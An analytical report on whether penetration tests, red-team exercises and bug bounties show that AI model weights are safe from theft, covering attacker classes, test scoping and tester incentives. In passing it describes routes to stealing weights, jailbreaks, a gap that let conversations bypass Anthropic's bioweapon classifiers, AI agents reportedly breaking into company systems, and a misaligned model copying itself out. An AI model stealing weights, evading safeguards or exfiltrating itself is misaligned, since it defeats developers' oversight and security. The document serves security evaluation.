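# Penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties as evidence of AI model weight security

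## Model weights, likely thieves and the three kinds of security test

In penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find security weaknesses. Software companies and governments have used these tests for decades. Developers of advanced AI models use them too, and cite them as evidence that the weights of their most capable models are protected from theft. How strongly a test supports that claim, if at all, depends on what the testers attacked and which thief the developer has in mind.

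### What a thief would take

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singles them out because they contain the result of everything expensive in building a model, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs but still has to pay for the computing needed to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

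The weights of a leading model already took up terabytes in 2024, which makes them harder to copy out unnoticed than a document. But they are kept and used in many places. Training clusters hold the weights during training, and storage systems keep the finished versions. Researchers load them for further training, staff use the model internally, and serving machines run it for customers, often in a partner's cloud. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. Locking all the copies away would stop work that needs direct access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, lists training, running the model, fine-tuning it and studying its inner workings among the jobs that need such access. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack route. A test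 of the best-guarded copy is therefore weak evidence of how secure the others are.

A company cannot recall copied model weights the way it can change a stolen password or rebuild a compromised machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains this problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy can keep it and pass it on. Stolen weights would pose similar risks, and the thief could remove the safeguards without the legal and commercial worries that restrain a developer.

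The *International AI Safety Report* reported that, as of December 2025, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known. A year and a half earlier, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The counts probably differ because a leak can happen without a break-in. The lack of a publicly known theft also does not show that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Developers can usually report only that they have seen no sign of a theft, as OpenAI did when the FBI arrested one of its engineers over a hidden recording device (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing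 recording device*).

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by what they can bring to a single operation and calls the result "operational capacity", or OC. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint the definitions:

- **OC1, amateurs:** one person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no foothold in the organisation.
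- **OC2, opportunistic professionals:** one broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, some attack infrastructure of their own, no foothold.
- **OC3, crime syndicates and insiders:** ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access.
- **OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions:** 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications.
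- **OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states:** 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades.

Each class includes the capacities of the ones before it. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

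OC3 needs the most care because it puts a criminal gang and a disgruntled employee in one class. RAND groups them because robust defence against either costs about the same, though it admits that the measures overlap only in part. A developer that claims protection against OC3 is therefore claiming protection against both, but a test by outsiders who start with no inside access or knowledge provides little evidence about the employee. All five definitions describe human effort, and none covers an AI system acting on its own. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), however, described AI agents that ran code on 41 production servers at the AI company Hugging Face and penetrated OpenAI's own systems.

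The same RAND report lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment or even a military takeover of the building. RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. They rated eight routes as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals has little reason to defend against those eight.

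These scores are less precise than they look. They assume a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences, so they do not estimate anyone's chance of stealing weights from a particular AI developer. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but they disagreed widely about physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence and state attackers. The count of attack routes is better supported than the scores, because RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of them.

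The routes to theft are often independent, and this matters most when interpreting a test. For example, strong defences against malicious code do nothing about a bribed engineer. In distillation, an attacker trains a second model on the first model's answers without ever touching the stored file. US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation copies a model's capabilities rather than its weights, but RAND counts it as a way of mimicking the weights, and a break-in test of the storage servers could not reveal it.

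### Three kinds of test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in named systems within a fixed period. The testers may be outside specialists or the company's own staff, and their initial knowledge of the systems varies widely. *Penetration Testing*, from the engineering association IEEE, distinguishes black-box tests, where the testers know only the target's identity, from white-box tests, where they have the documentation and source code. Gray-box tests lie in between and may begin with an ordinary user's account, for example. The testers report their findings to the client.

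A red-team exercise starts from a goal, which for an AI developer might be to reach the weights. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes such an exercise as a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions" under realistic conditions. A penetration tester tries to find many flaws in one system, while a red team may need to combine only one flaw from each of several systems. The team may also deceive people. The US control text that ATO Pathways reproduces includes approaches by email, telephone and personal conversation. The exercise also tests the defenders, since a team that reaches the weights unnoticed has exposed a failure of monitoring as well as whatever let it in.

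A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in listed systems. The company does not choose who takes part or how hard they try, and participants look where they expect to be paid. People who find nothing usually leave no report, so the programme's record consists almost entirely of successful searches.

| Test | Who attacks | What they seek | For how long | Who sees the result |
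|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Hired specialists or in-house staff | Exploitable weaknesses in named systems | A fixed period | The developer, in a report |
| Red-team exercise | A hired or in-house team playing a chosen adversary | A goal, such as reaching the weights, preferably unnoticed | A fixed period, usually longer | The developer's management, then its defenders |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders who accept the programme's terms | Flaws that earn a payment | As long as the offer stands | The developer and the person who reported the flaw |

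The last column is the awkward one for an outside judge, who normally sees whatever the developer decides to publish.

RAND ties these tests to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number. SL2 includes outside reviews and bug bounties. SL3 adds continuing penetration tests, attempts to break into the buildings, and red-teaming by an elite external team. That team has substantial funding and access to designs and code, and its scenarios include theft by an insider. At SL4, the testers need experience with intelligence agencies, and the developer stages attempts to get the weights out of its systems. SL5 adds a search for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. RAND thought SL5 was unattainable in 2024.

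In RAND's scheme, a bug bounty by itself is a measure for a company worried about opportunists, so it would be odd to offer one as evidence that model weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service. RAND lists the tests among dozens of measures a developer should take. The scheme is limited because a developer can meet the testing recommendation by commissioning a test, whatever the testers find.

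### Red-teaming a model is a different exercise

Different groups have used the term "red team" in different ways. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The US National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI developers began using the term for prompting a model to see whether it will produce harmful or incorrect output. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found it unclear what this newer practice covers and how it relates to the older one.

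In model red-teaming, the tester uses prompts to try to get a forbidden answer out of the model, while a security red team tries to break in and steal the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that manipulating a model through prompts can produce unsafe behaviour for a while but does not give anyone an unrestricted copy.

"Red-teaming" can mean testing a model's safeguards against misuse rather than trying to steal its weights. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025), which Britain's AI Security Institute files under the heading "Red Team", describes work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find vulnerabilities in their models' safeguards and strengthen them. OpenAI says the institute red-teamed its protections against biological misuse, with access to unreleased safeguards and to model versions with some guardrails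 removed. Such tests may show that a model is hard to talk into helping with a weapon, but they provide no evidence about whether its weights could be stolen, and a thief who held the weights could retrain the safeguards away. The institute listed a dozen other posts under the same heading between February 2025 and September 2026, on subjects such as misaligned behaviour, jailbreaks and monitoring, and none of them reports an attempt to steal weights.

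The two communities' published work rarely overlaps either. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers on security red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a network or exploiting conventional software. Commissioned tests seldom become papers, so practice inside the companies may be less divided.

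Sinha and colleagues argue that the two fields should merge because real attackers take whichever path is weakest. Their opponents reply that AI flaws differ in kind and need their own programmes and rules. Sinha and colleagues have a point about model weights in at least one case. RAND's 38 routes include prompt-triggered code execution, in which a malicious prompt causes the software around a model to run the attacker's code. A model red-teamer who managed that on a serving machine would have found a step towards the weights. The fields may also overlap when a misaligned model tries to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a form of insider threat. Whether a test is evidence about weight security therefore depends on what the testers tried to reach, not on the test's label.

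### The question to put to any test

Someone weighing a test as evidence has to ask: which claim, about which attacker, over what period, does it bear on?

Security claims differ between developers, and one developer may make different claims for different models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that asks for only security level 2 when a model reaches a first threshold of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reason given is that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to pose a theft threat on the scale of OC3. For models that reach a threshold in automating AI research, the same framework recommends level 4, provided that the whole field adopts it. A test that supports the first claim may be nearly irrelevant to the second. Anthropic names attackers whom its security claim does not cover,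 and a test that imitates one of them assesses protection that the company does not claim to provide.

Suppose that four testers spend three weeks attacking a developer's public interface and fail to get in. That is twelve person-weeks of work. Ten criminals working for three months, a modest reading of OC3, would have about 130, and no contract would confine them to the public interface. The test supports a claim only about that interface, as the software stood during those three weeks, against an attacker with roughly OC2 resources. Even within those limits, the failed attempt only lowers the probability that a way in exists. The test did not cover an engineer with a grudge or a second copy of the weights in a partner's cloud.

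## Setting the scope and the rules of a commissioned test

Before testing starts, the developer agrees a scope with the testers and sets the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints on how the testing may proceed. These decisions determine whether the testers can try to reach a second copy of the weights or act as a disgruntled engineer. A reader told only that "independent experts tested our security" does not know the scope or the rules.

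Practice varies widely. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) leaves almost every choice to the organisation that orders the test. EU rules for finance are stricter. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), authorities can require large banks, payment firms, exchanges and insurers to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", and a public authority has to approve the scope. These tests are effectively red-team exercises, modelled on an earlier European framework called TIBER-EU. The regulation does not apply to AI developers, but it is a useful comparison for how demanding a scope can be.

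### From the goal to the report

Scoping starts with a goal. NIST's examples include checking compliance with a rule, finding exploitable flaws in a group of systems and seeing how well staff detect an intrusion. A company can meet the first goal without anybody trying to reach the weights. Under the DORA rules, the goals are "flags", specific objectives inside the institution's systems that the testers try to reach. The institution must state whether each flag concerns confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability. Weight theft is a breach of confidentiality, so a test whose flags all concern keeping a service running provides no evidence about it. An outside intelligence firm also studies who might attack the institution. The testers then play out at least three scenarios, at most one of which may depart from known threats. An AI developer could similarly state which of RAND's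 attacker classes its testers were imitating.

NIST advises naming the permitted systems by network address and listing the forbidden ones separately. Its example of a forbidden system is a payroll database that the organisation considers too important to risk, and a developer could leave out a training cluster on the same grounds. Under the DORA procedure, the firm first lists all its critical or important functions and must give a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. Its management body approves the document, and then the authority does, if the scope is complete and would make for an effective test. For an outside judge, the written reason for each omission may be the most valuable thing the regulation requires. But the firm draws up the list itself, so a forgotten copy of the weights would still be left out.

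NIST considers it reasonable to scan a small sample of machines when the organisation manages and configures them all alike. This may justify sampling from a thousand identical serving machines, but not from a research cluster, where people install their own tools and permissions accumulate over time. Test results from the serving machines therefore cannot be applied to the research cluster.

The parties then settle where the testers begin. External testers start from the internet with no account. Internal testers start on the company's network, usually with an ordinary user's access, though the client can grant as much as an administrator's. When one team does both, NIST advises running the external test first so that the testers do not carry inside knowledge into it. The DORA rules also allow "leg-ups", which are information or access that the firm gives the testers when they get stuck.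 If a team reaches the weights after two leg-ups, the defences at those two points held against this team for as long as it tried, and the defences beyond them failed. The testers' report must list the leg-ups, and without that list a reader cannot tell which defences held and which failed.

Rules on technique can restrict a test more than they appear to. NIST says prohibited activities should be stated unambiguously, and gives creating and modifying files as an example. A tester under that ban cannot plant a tool on a machine and return to it the next day, as many intruders would. The testers' location can also affect the results. If their traffic passes through a firewall or another company's network, equipment there may block part of it and hide flaws that an attacker coming from elsewhere would find.

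Somebody also has to decide who knows about the test. In an overt test, the technical staff know and can help to limit the damage. NIST describes overt testing as cheaper, less risky and more common, but considers covert testing a better guide to everyday security, because administrators who expect an attack are more alert than usual. If the client tells administrators which addresses the testers will work from, the test gives little evidence of whether they would detect a real attack. The DORA rules require a small control team inside the firm to run the exercise in secret. Apart from that team, only the management body, the testers, the intelligence firm and the authority may know of the exercise, and it has a code name where possible. If the defenders notice something, the control team keeps the alarm from spreading and proposes a way to continue the test.

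Testers in a covert test must work slowly to stay hidden. According to NIST, they normally get in through the most basic weaknesses and do not try to find every weakness. A covert test that succeeds may therefore leave harder routes unexamined.

Stopping rules matter more for weights than for most targets. NIST describes tests that end when the testers gain a certain level of access, or when their next step would cause damage. A developer has good reason to stop them before they copy any weights, since a copy on a tester's laptop would be a serious leak. But then the developer doesn't learn whether its monitoring would have detected terabytes leaving its network. A dummy file of the same size, stored beside the real weights with the same permissions, would let the testers attempt the transfer safely.

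The DORA rules require the active phase to last at least 12 weeks. The head of the control team may suspend the test if it threatens data, property or critical services. As a last resort, and with the authority's agreement, the testers may continue in open cooperation with the defenders. That time counts towards the 12 weeks, so the stated duration can include days when the defenders knew about the test.

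At the end, the testers have four weeks to report which flags they reached and missed, which attack paths worked and failed, what help they received and where they departed from the plan. The defenders write a separate account of what they detected. The authority then issues an attestation that the bank ran the test properly. It must list the dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions that the testers did not test, and the length of the active phase. It need not include whether the testers reached their flags, so a bank could hold a valid attestation after a test in which they reached every one.

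### What the usual exclusions take away

Developers and their testers tend to leave out the same things, mostly for respectable reasons.

The European Commission warns that testing live production systems can interrupt service, crash or damage systems, and cause data to be lost, altered or disclosed. NIST suggests that organisations consider testing a similarly configured copy instead, but warns that copies usually differ from the original and that testers can miss vulnerabilities as a result. A fresh copy of a serving system may lack the old accounts, temporary permissions and forgotten connections that build up around the real one, and a thief might exploit these to steal model weights. The financial rules require testing on live systems despite the risks, so a developer that excludes live systems is choosing how much risk to accept.

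NIST says that when part of an organisation's systems sits on another party's network, that party must usually agree to the test plan in writing, and that systems shared between organisations need similar agreement. The large cloud companies generally let customers attack the accounts, virtual machines and software that the customers control. They forbid denial-of-service attacks and attempts to reach other customers' data, and they do not let customers test the shared infrastructure underneath. A developer's test can therefore show whether the developer has set its own permissions badly, but not whether a flaw in the provider's administrative systems or a dishonest employee of the provider would expose the weights.

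This gap is difficult for one customer to close, but financial regulation offers a partial solution. Under the DORA rules, several financial institutions that depend on the same provider can hold a pooled test, which must include the provider's own underlying systems in at least one scenario. AI developers that rent computing from the same few companies could ask for a similar arrangement.

Many scopes also forbid testers to deceive staff. NIST notes that targeting individuals can embarrass them, and a company may reasonably worry about losing its employees' trust. A test under this rule doesn't show whether an engineer would type a password into a false login page or approve a request from someone posing as a colleague. When the scope rules out physical entry, usually to avoid a dangerous confrontation between testers and guards, the test provides no evidence about the security of locks,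 badge readers or unattended machines.

Bans on disruption limit a test less, because a thief after the weights normally wants to go unnoticed. A tester who may not knock out a service can still imitate most of the theft, but can't test a diversion in which the attacker causes an outage and copies the weights while the defenders are busy with it.

Developers have strong reasons to exclude some systems from a test. Testers need permission to act legally, and a developer cannot give it for systems that belong to someone else. A test that took down a service with millions of users would do some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Time and money are also limited, and ten days spent on one service will probably uncover more of its flaws than ten days spread over the whole company. NIST accepts that testing often has a narrow scope because resources are limited, and does not treat it as a comprehensive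 evaluation. A narrow test suits a developer that wants to repair one service, but it is misleading when the developer cites it to support a claim about every route to the weights.

### Ten routes and one clean report

A hypothetical developer commissions a test with an ordinary scope. The testers have three weeks to attack its public services from the internet, plus a copy of the system that serves its model. They have no accounts and may guess passwords, but they may not deceive anyone, enter a building or touch another company's systems. Here are ten ways somebody might reach the weights.

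| Route to the weights | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the public interface to the model | Yes | Listed |
| Outdated software on an internet-facing server | Yes | Listed |
| A weak password on a remote login page | Yes | Listed, and guessing is allowed |
| A malicious prompt that makes a serving machine run the attacker's code | In part | Tested on a copy only |
| An employee tricked into giving access | No | Ban on deception |
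| An engineer who already has access and copies the file | No | Testers start outside |
| A second copy of the weights on a research cluster | No | Not on the list of systems |
| A flaw in the cloud provider's own systems | No | No consent from the provider |
| Software that a supplier delivers with a hidden weakness | No | Third party |
| Entry to an office or data centre | No | Ban on physical entry |

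The testers find nothing, and the developer truthfully announces that an independent firm found no route to its weights. But nobody has learned anything about the security of six of the ten routes.

The announcement should reassure a reader only a little. If each of the ten routes independently has a 10% chance of being open to the attacker in question, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Even if the testers were certain to find any opening in the three covered routes and had an even chance of finding one in the fourth, their clean report would lower that figure only to about 50%. If the developer had also listed the research cluster and let the testers start from an engineer's account, a clean report of the same quality would have lowered it to about 38%.

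The 10% is made up, and real routes are neither equally likely nor independent. The drop may well be smaller, because companies tend to guard their public services best, and this scope covers those routes. With a different scope, the drop could be larger.

### The traffic that Anthropic's classifiers missed

Coverage can also have gaps that nobody intended. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* disclosed such a gap in the company's safeguards against misuse. A test of weight security could go wrong in the same way, although this gap did not concern the security of the company's weights.

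Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters that check a model's conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026, conversations on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, bypassed the filters. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges in that period. The blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives the same figures. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviewers had no record to examine.

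Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message people had sent during the period. The Next Web reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming exercises accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring about the consequences, provided the model missed little, but less so about Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems. The company concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely. Its previous risk report, published in February while the gap was open, had not included the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

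A bounty on the classifiers could have exposed this gap only if Anthropic had listed the feedback platforms, given participants a contractor's account and told them which requests the classifier should block. A participant might then have found the gap with a single forbidden question. Anthropic had bounty programmes for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that it gets past the safeguards. But someone looking for a jailbreak works on a channel where the classifier is running, and so learns nothing about a channel where it is absent. thezvi makes the related point that anyone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have done so literally, without a jailbreak.

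Even testing on the unfiltered platforms did not close the gap. By subtraction, 378 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming exercises, so testers were sending dangerous requests through those platforms. They may not have seen the missing block as a fault, because model red-teamers often study a model without its filters. Anthropic also deliberately exempts some users from these classifiers, which makes an accidental exemption easier to overlook.

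Anthropic would have had a better chance of finding the exchanges its classifiers had not processed if it had listed every path by which people reached its models and compared the number of exchanges on each path with the number processed. NIST calls this kind of review of settings, logs and documents "examination" and considers it more likely than testing to uncover weaknesses in policy and configuration. The equivalent for weights is to list every place that holds a copy and check that access controls and monitoring are switched on there. A developer that has not done this cannot know what its penetration testers left out.

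### What a scope statement has to disclose

A reader can use a test as evidence about weight security only if the developer publishes, or shows to someone the reader trusts, the following facts:

- the goal, and the kind of attacker the testers were imitating;
- how many places hold or load the weights, by type, and which of them the testers could attack;
- the reason for each omission;
- whether the testers attacked live systems or copies, and how the copies differed;
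- which cloud providers, suppliers and partners gave consent, and for what;
- the access the testers had at the start and any help they received later;
- the techniques they could not use, especially deception, physical entry and moving data out;
- who inside the company knew about the test;
- the dates, the time actually spent attacking, and any suspension;
- changes to the scope after the test began, since a client could withdraw a system just as the testers were getting close to it;
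- what would have counted as success, and whether the testers achieved it.

Such a statement can leave out the details that would make a full test plan useful to a thief. For example, "the testers could attack two of the five places where we store the weights, both of them live" contains no address, product name or flaw. If a developer considers even that too sensitive, it can show the complete scope to an outside body and publish that body's attestation. The DORA procedure is similar, and the authority can ask for reports with the sensitive details removed. In addition to the contents DORA makes compulsory, an attestation about weights would need to state whether the testers reached them.

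## Choosing and paying the testers

Two firms given the same scope can look in different places and describe the same weakness differently. The developer usually picks the firm, pays it and receives its report, so the testers' income depends on a company that their findings could embarrass. The best causal evidence of how this affects reports comes from pollution audits in India.

### How a developer hires a testing firm

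Normally the developer's security staff shortlist firms, ask for prices and sign a contract with one. Even under the DORA rules for finance, the bank itself hires the testers. An AI developer has a good reason to keep the choice to itself, because testers learn how it guards its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft and stolen credentials among the risks of giving outside evaluators access to a leading model. The paper is about evaluators, but a team that attacks the storage systems would learn even more that a thief could use. The developer will therefore tend to hire a firm it already knows, whose methods its defenders may have seen before.

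The fee limits how thoroughly the testers search. A firm that won the job with a low fixed price can protect its margin by running an automated scanner and writing up the output. A bonus for reaching the weights would push the testers towards that goal and away from flaws that don't obviously lead to the weights. If the client withholds part of the fee until it accepts the report, the testers have a reason to write a report that the client will accept.

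Contracts commonly make the report confidential and let the client decide who else sees it. The testers send a draft, the client comments and the testers revise. This review is partly necessary because outside testers can misunderstand a system, and factual errors make the report less useful to the engineers who fix the problems. But the client can also use its comments to persuade the testers to downgrade a finding from "critical" to "moderate", or to move it from the summary, which customers may see, to an appendix that only engineers will read. An outside body could judge these edits if the testers kept the first draft.

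A testing firm may also hope to win next year's test, sell a monitoring product or do the repair work, and these incentives can favor different results. A firm that sells repairs gains from a long list of serious findings, while a firm that wants to be rehired by a client in need of a clean certificate gains from a short one. A reader who knows only that the tester was "independent" cannot tell which of these incentives applied.

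### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that everyone involved considered this market unreliable. An audit could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then roughly $200 to $300, and the average among plants that reported a payment was about 24,000 rupees. Most plants paid less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

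The researchers worked with the regulator and took in all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
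- Technical staff from an independent agency made unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks, on a random 20% of the auditors' visits. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The same agencies also back-checked a random sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could independently measure how inaccurate ordinary audits were. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. On average, reported pollution was 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the back-checks found.

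Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Auditors' readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the back-checks, closing at least half of the gap. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly when the plant had neither chosen nor paid it.

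The researchers also surveyed pollution at all the plants about six months after the last audit visit, and found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations in the group under the new rules. The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment introduced the four changes as one package, so its results do not separate the effect of random assignment from that of back-checks. A second arm tested more frequent inspections alone. Retired regulatory staff roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to the study's funder. The inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the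 plants' pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and any penalty. A developer that orders more tests without binding itself to act on the results may see equally little change.

### How far this carries over to security testing

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and security testing differs from pollution auditing in ways that matter.

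A biased tester is harder to catch than a biased pollution auditor. A second agency can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney a week later, but nobody knows how many ways there are into a developer's systems. If a second team finds a flaw that the first team missed, the first may have been lazy, lenient or just unlucky. The tester also has less need to lie. A biased auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number, whereas a tester can spend the days on the systems least likely to have flaws and truthfully report finding nothing.

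The client's motives also differ. A plant in Gujarat wanted a reading below the limit, because a high one could lead to a fine or closure, and it gained nothing from an accurate one. A developer that orders a private test to find and fix flaws wastes its money if the testers go easy. But one that orders a test to show to customers, regulators or investors has motives much closer to the plant's. The Gujarat result therefore applies best to tests ordered for show, which are also the ones outsiders are most likely to hear about.

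Evidence from credit rating, a more sophisticated profession, supports the same conclusion, though it is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, even though rating agencies have reputations to protect.

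The direction of the bias carries over to security testing, but the sizes do not, so 29% is not a sound estimate of how many clean security reports are false.

### What a certificate examines

An honest tester can still miss things, so buyers often look for accreditation. Two British schemes are among the best known. CREST, an industry body, assesses a firm's procedures, testing methods and handling of client data, and separately examines individual testers. CHECK, run by the National Cyber Security Centre, approves firms to test the systems of government and critical infrastructure, and requires qualified and security-cleared staff. Both schemes screen out amateurs, but passing a practical exam shows only that a tester can find known types of flaw in a prepared system, not that they can find an unknown path through a research cluster built for training AI. Neither certificate shows that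 a tester has the experience with intelligence agencies that RAND wants testers to have at security level 4.

Certification did not stop auditors from reporting false readings under Gujarat's old scheme. Every audit team had to meet technical standards and be recertified every two years, and a team that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

A developer could measure how much results depend on the tester by giving two teams the same systems without letting them confer. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and five appear on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 12, or about 42%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there are about 24 in total. The teams found 17 between them, so about seven remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easier flaws. The estimate also covers only flaws that these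 two teams could have recognised. Even so, readers would learn more about the quality of the search from the number of teams and their shared findings than from a certificate.

### OpenAI's work with Cathedral and Hacktron

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was planning its next "internal security sprint" with Cathedral, whose researchers would use OpenAI's models and work alongside its staff to test its defences. Four days later it announced work with a second firm, Hacktron. That work concerns the security of OpenAI's systems where they connect to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had earlier partnered with SpecterOps for continuous red-teaming.

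Cathedral is a young company that builds offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US military. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded it, including its chief executive, Gavin Kliger, who had been the Pentagon's chief data officer (Constantin, 2026, *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*). A firm with that background may know something about how states attack that an ordinary web-application tester would not.

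OpenAI's announcement included a statement from Kliger, the head of the testing firm, made before his researchers began the sprint. He said OpenAI was "setting an important example" by working with outside firms and testing its defences with its own models. He was reasonably praising the decision to test and did not vouch for the defences. But if his researchers then found a serious weakness, his public praise would make the finding awkward for him as well as for OpenAI.

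The client's staff know where the old accounts and hurried workarounds are, so outside testers who work alongside them can spend their time attacking instead of mapping the network. But this makes the result harder to interpret as evidence, because a reader cannot easily tell whether the outsiders would have got in alone or whether the staff steered them towards known problems.

Using OpenAI's own models also has advantages and drawbacks. A strong model lets a small team examine far more code, and a thief may well use one too. But an attacker can choose any model. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that Hacktron's researchers, who broke into OpenAI accounts in July 2026, found their first flaw with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. If the testers and the client's staff rely on the same models, they may both miss the flaws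 those models tend to miss. Letting testers use models from several developers would reduce this risk.

A firm like Hacktron is worth consulting about which systems to test, because it has already found a path that OpenAI's own list left out. In July, its researchers reached internal code repositories through a community forum hosted by another company, and reported this through OpenAI's bounty programme. OpenAI fixed the fault on its side within a day. The researchers published their account on 13 September. Eight weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was working with them on the same general kind of weakness, in connections to outside services. The client would still need to let the firm name targets that the client would rather avoid.

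### Investors, customers and suppliers

A tester can depend on a developer for more than a fee. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has several ties to developers at once. Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired the firm to examine how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. This is model red-teaming, not a test of weight security, but a firm in this position could easily do both. In a press release, Irregular (2025) announced $80 million of investment led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and annual revenue in the millions. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* praises the firm for "embedding directly" with the labs.

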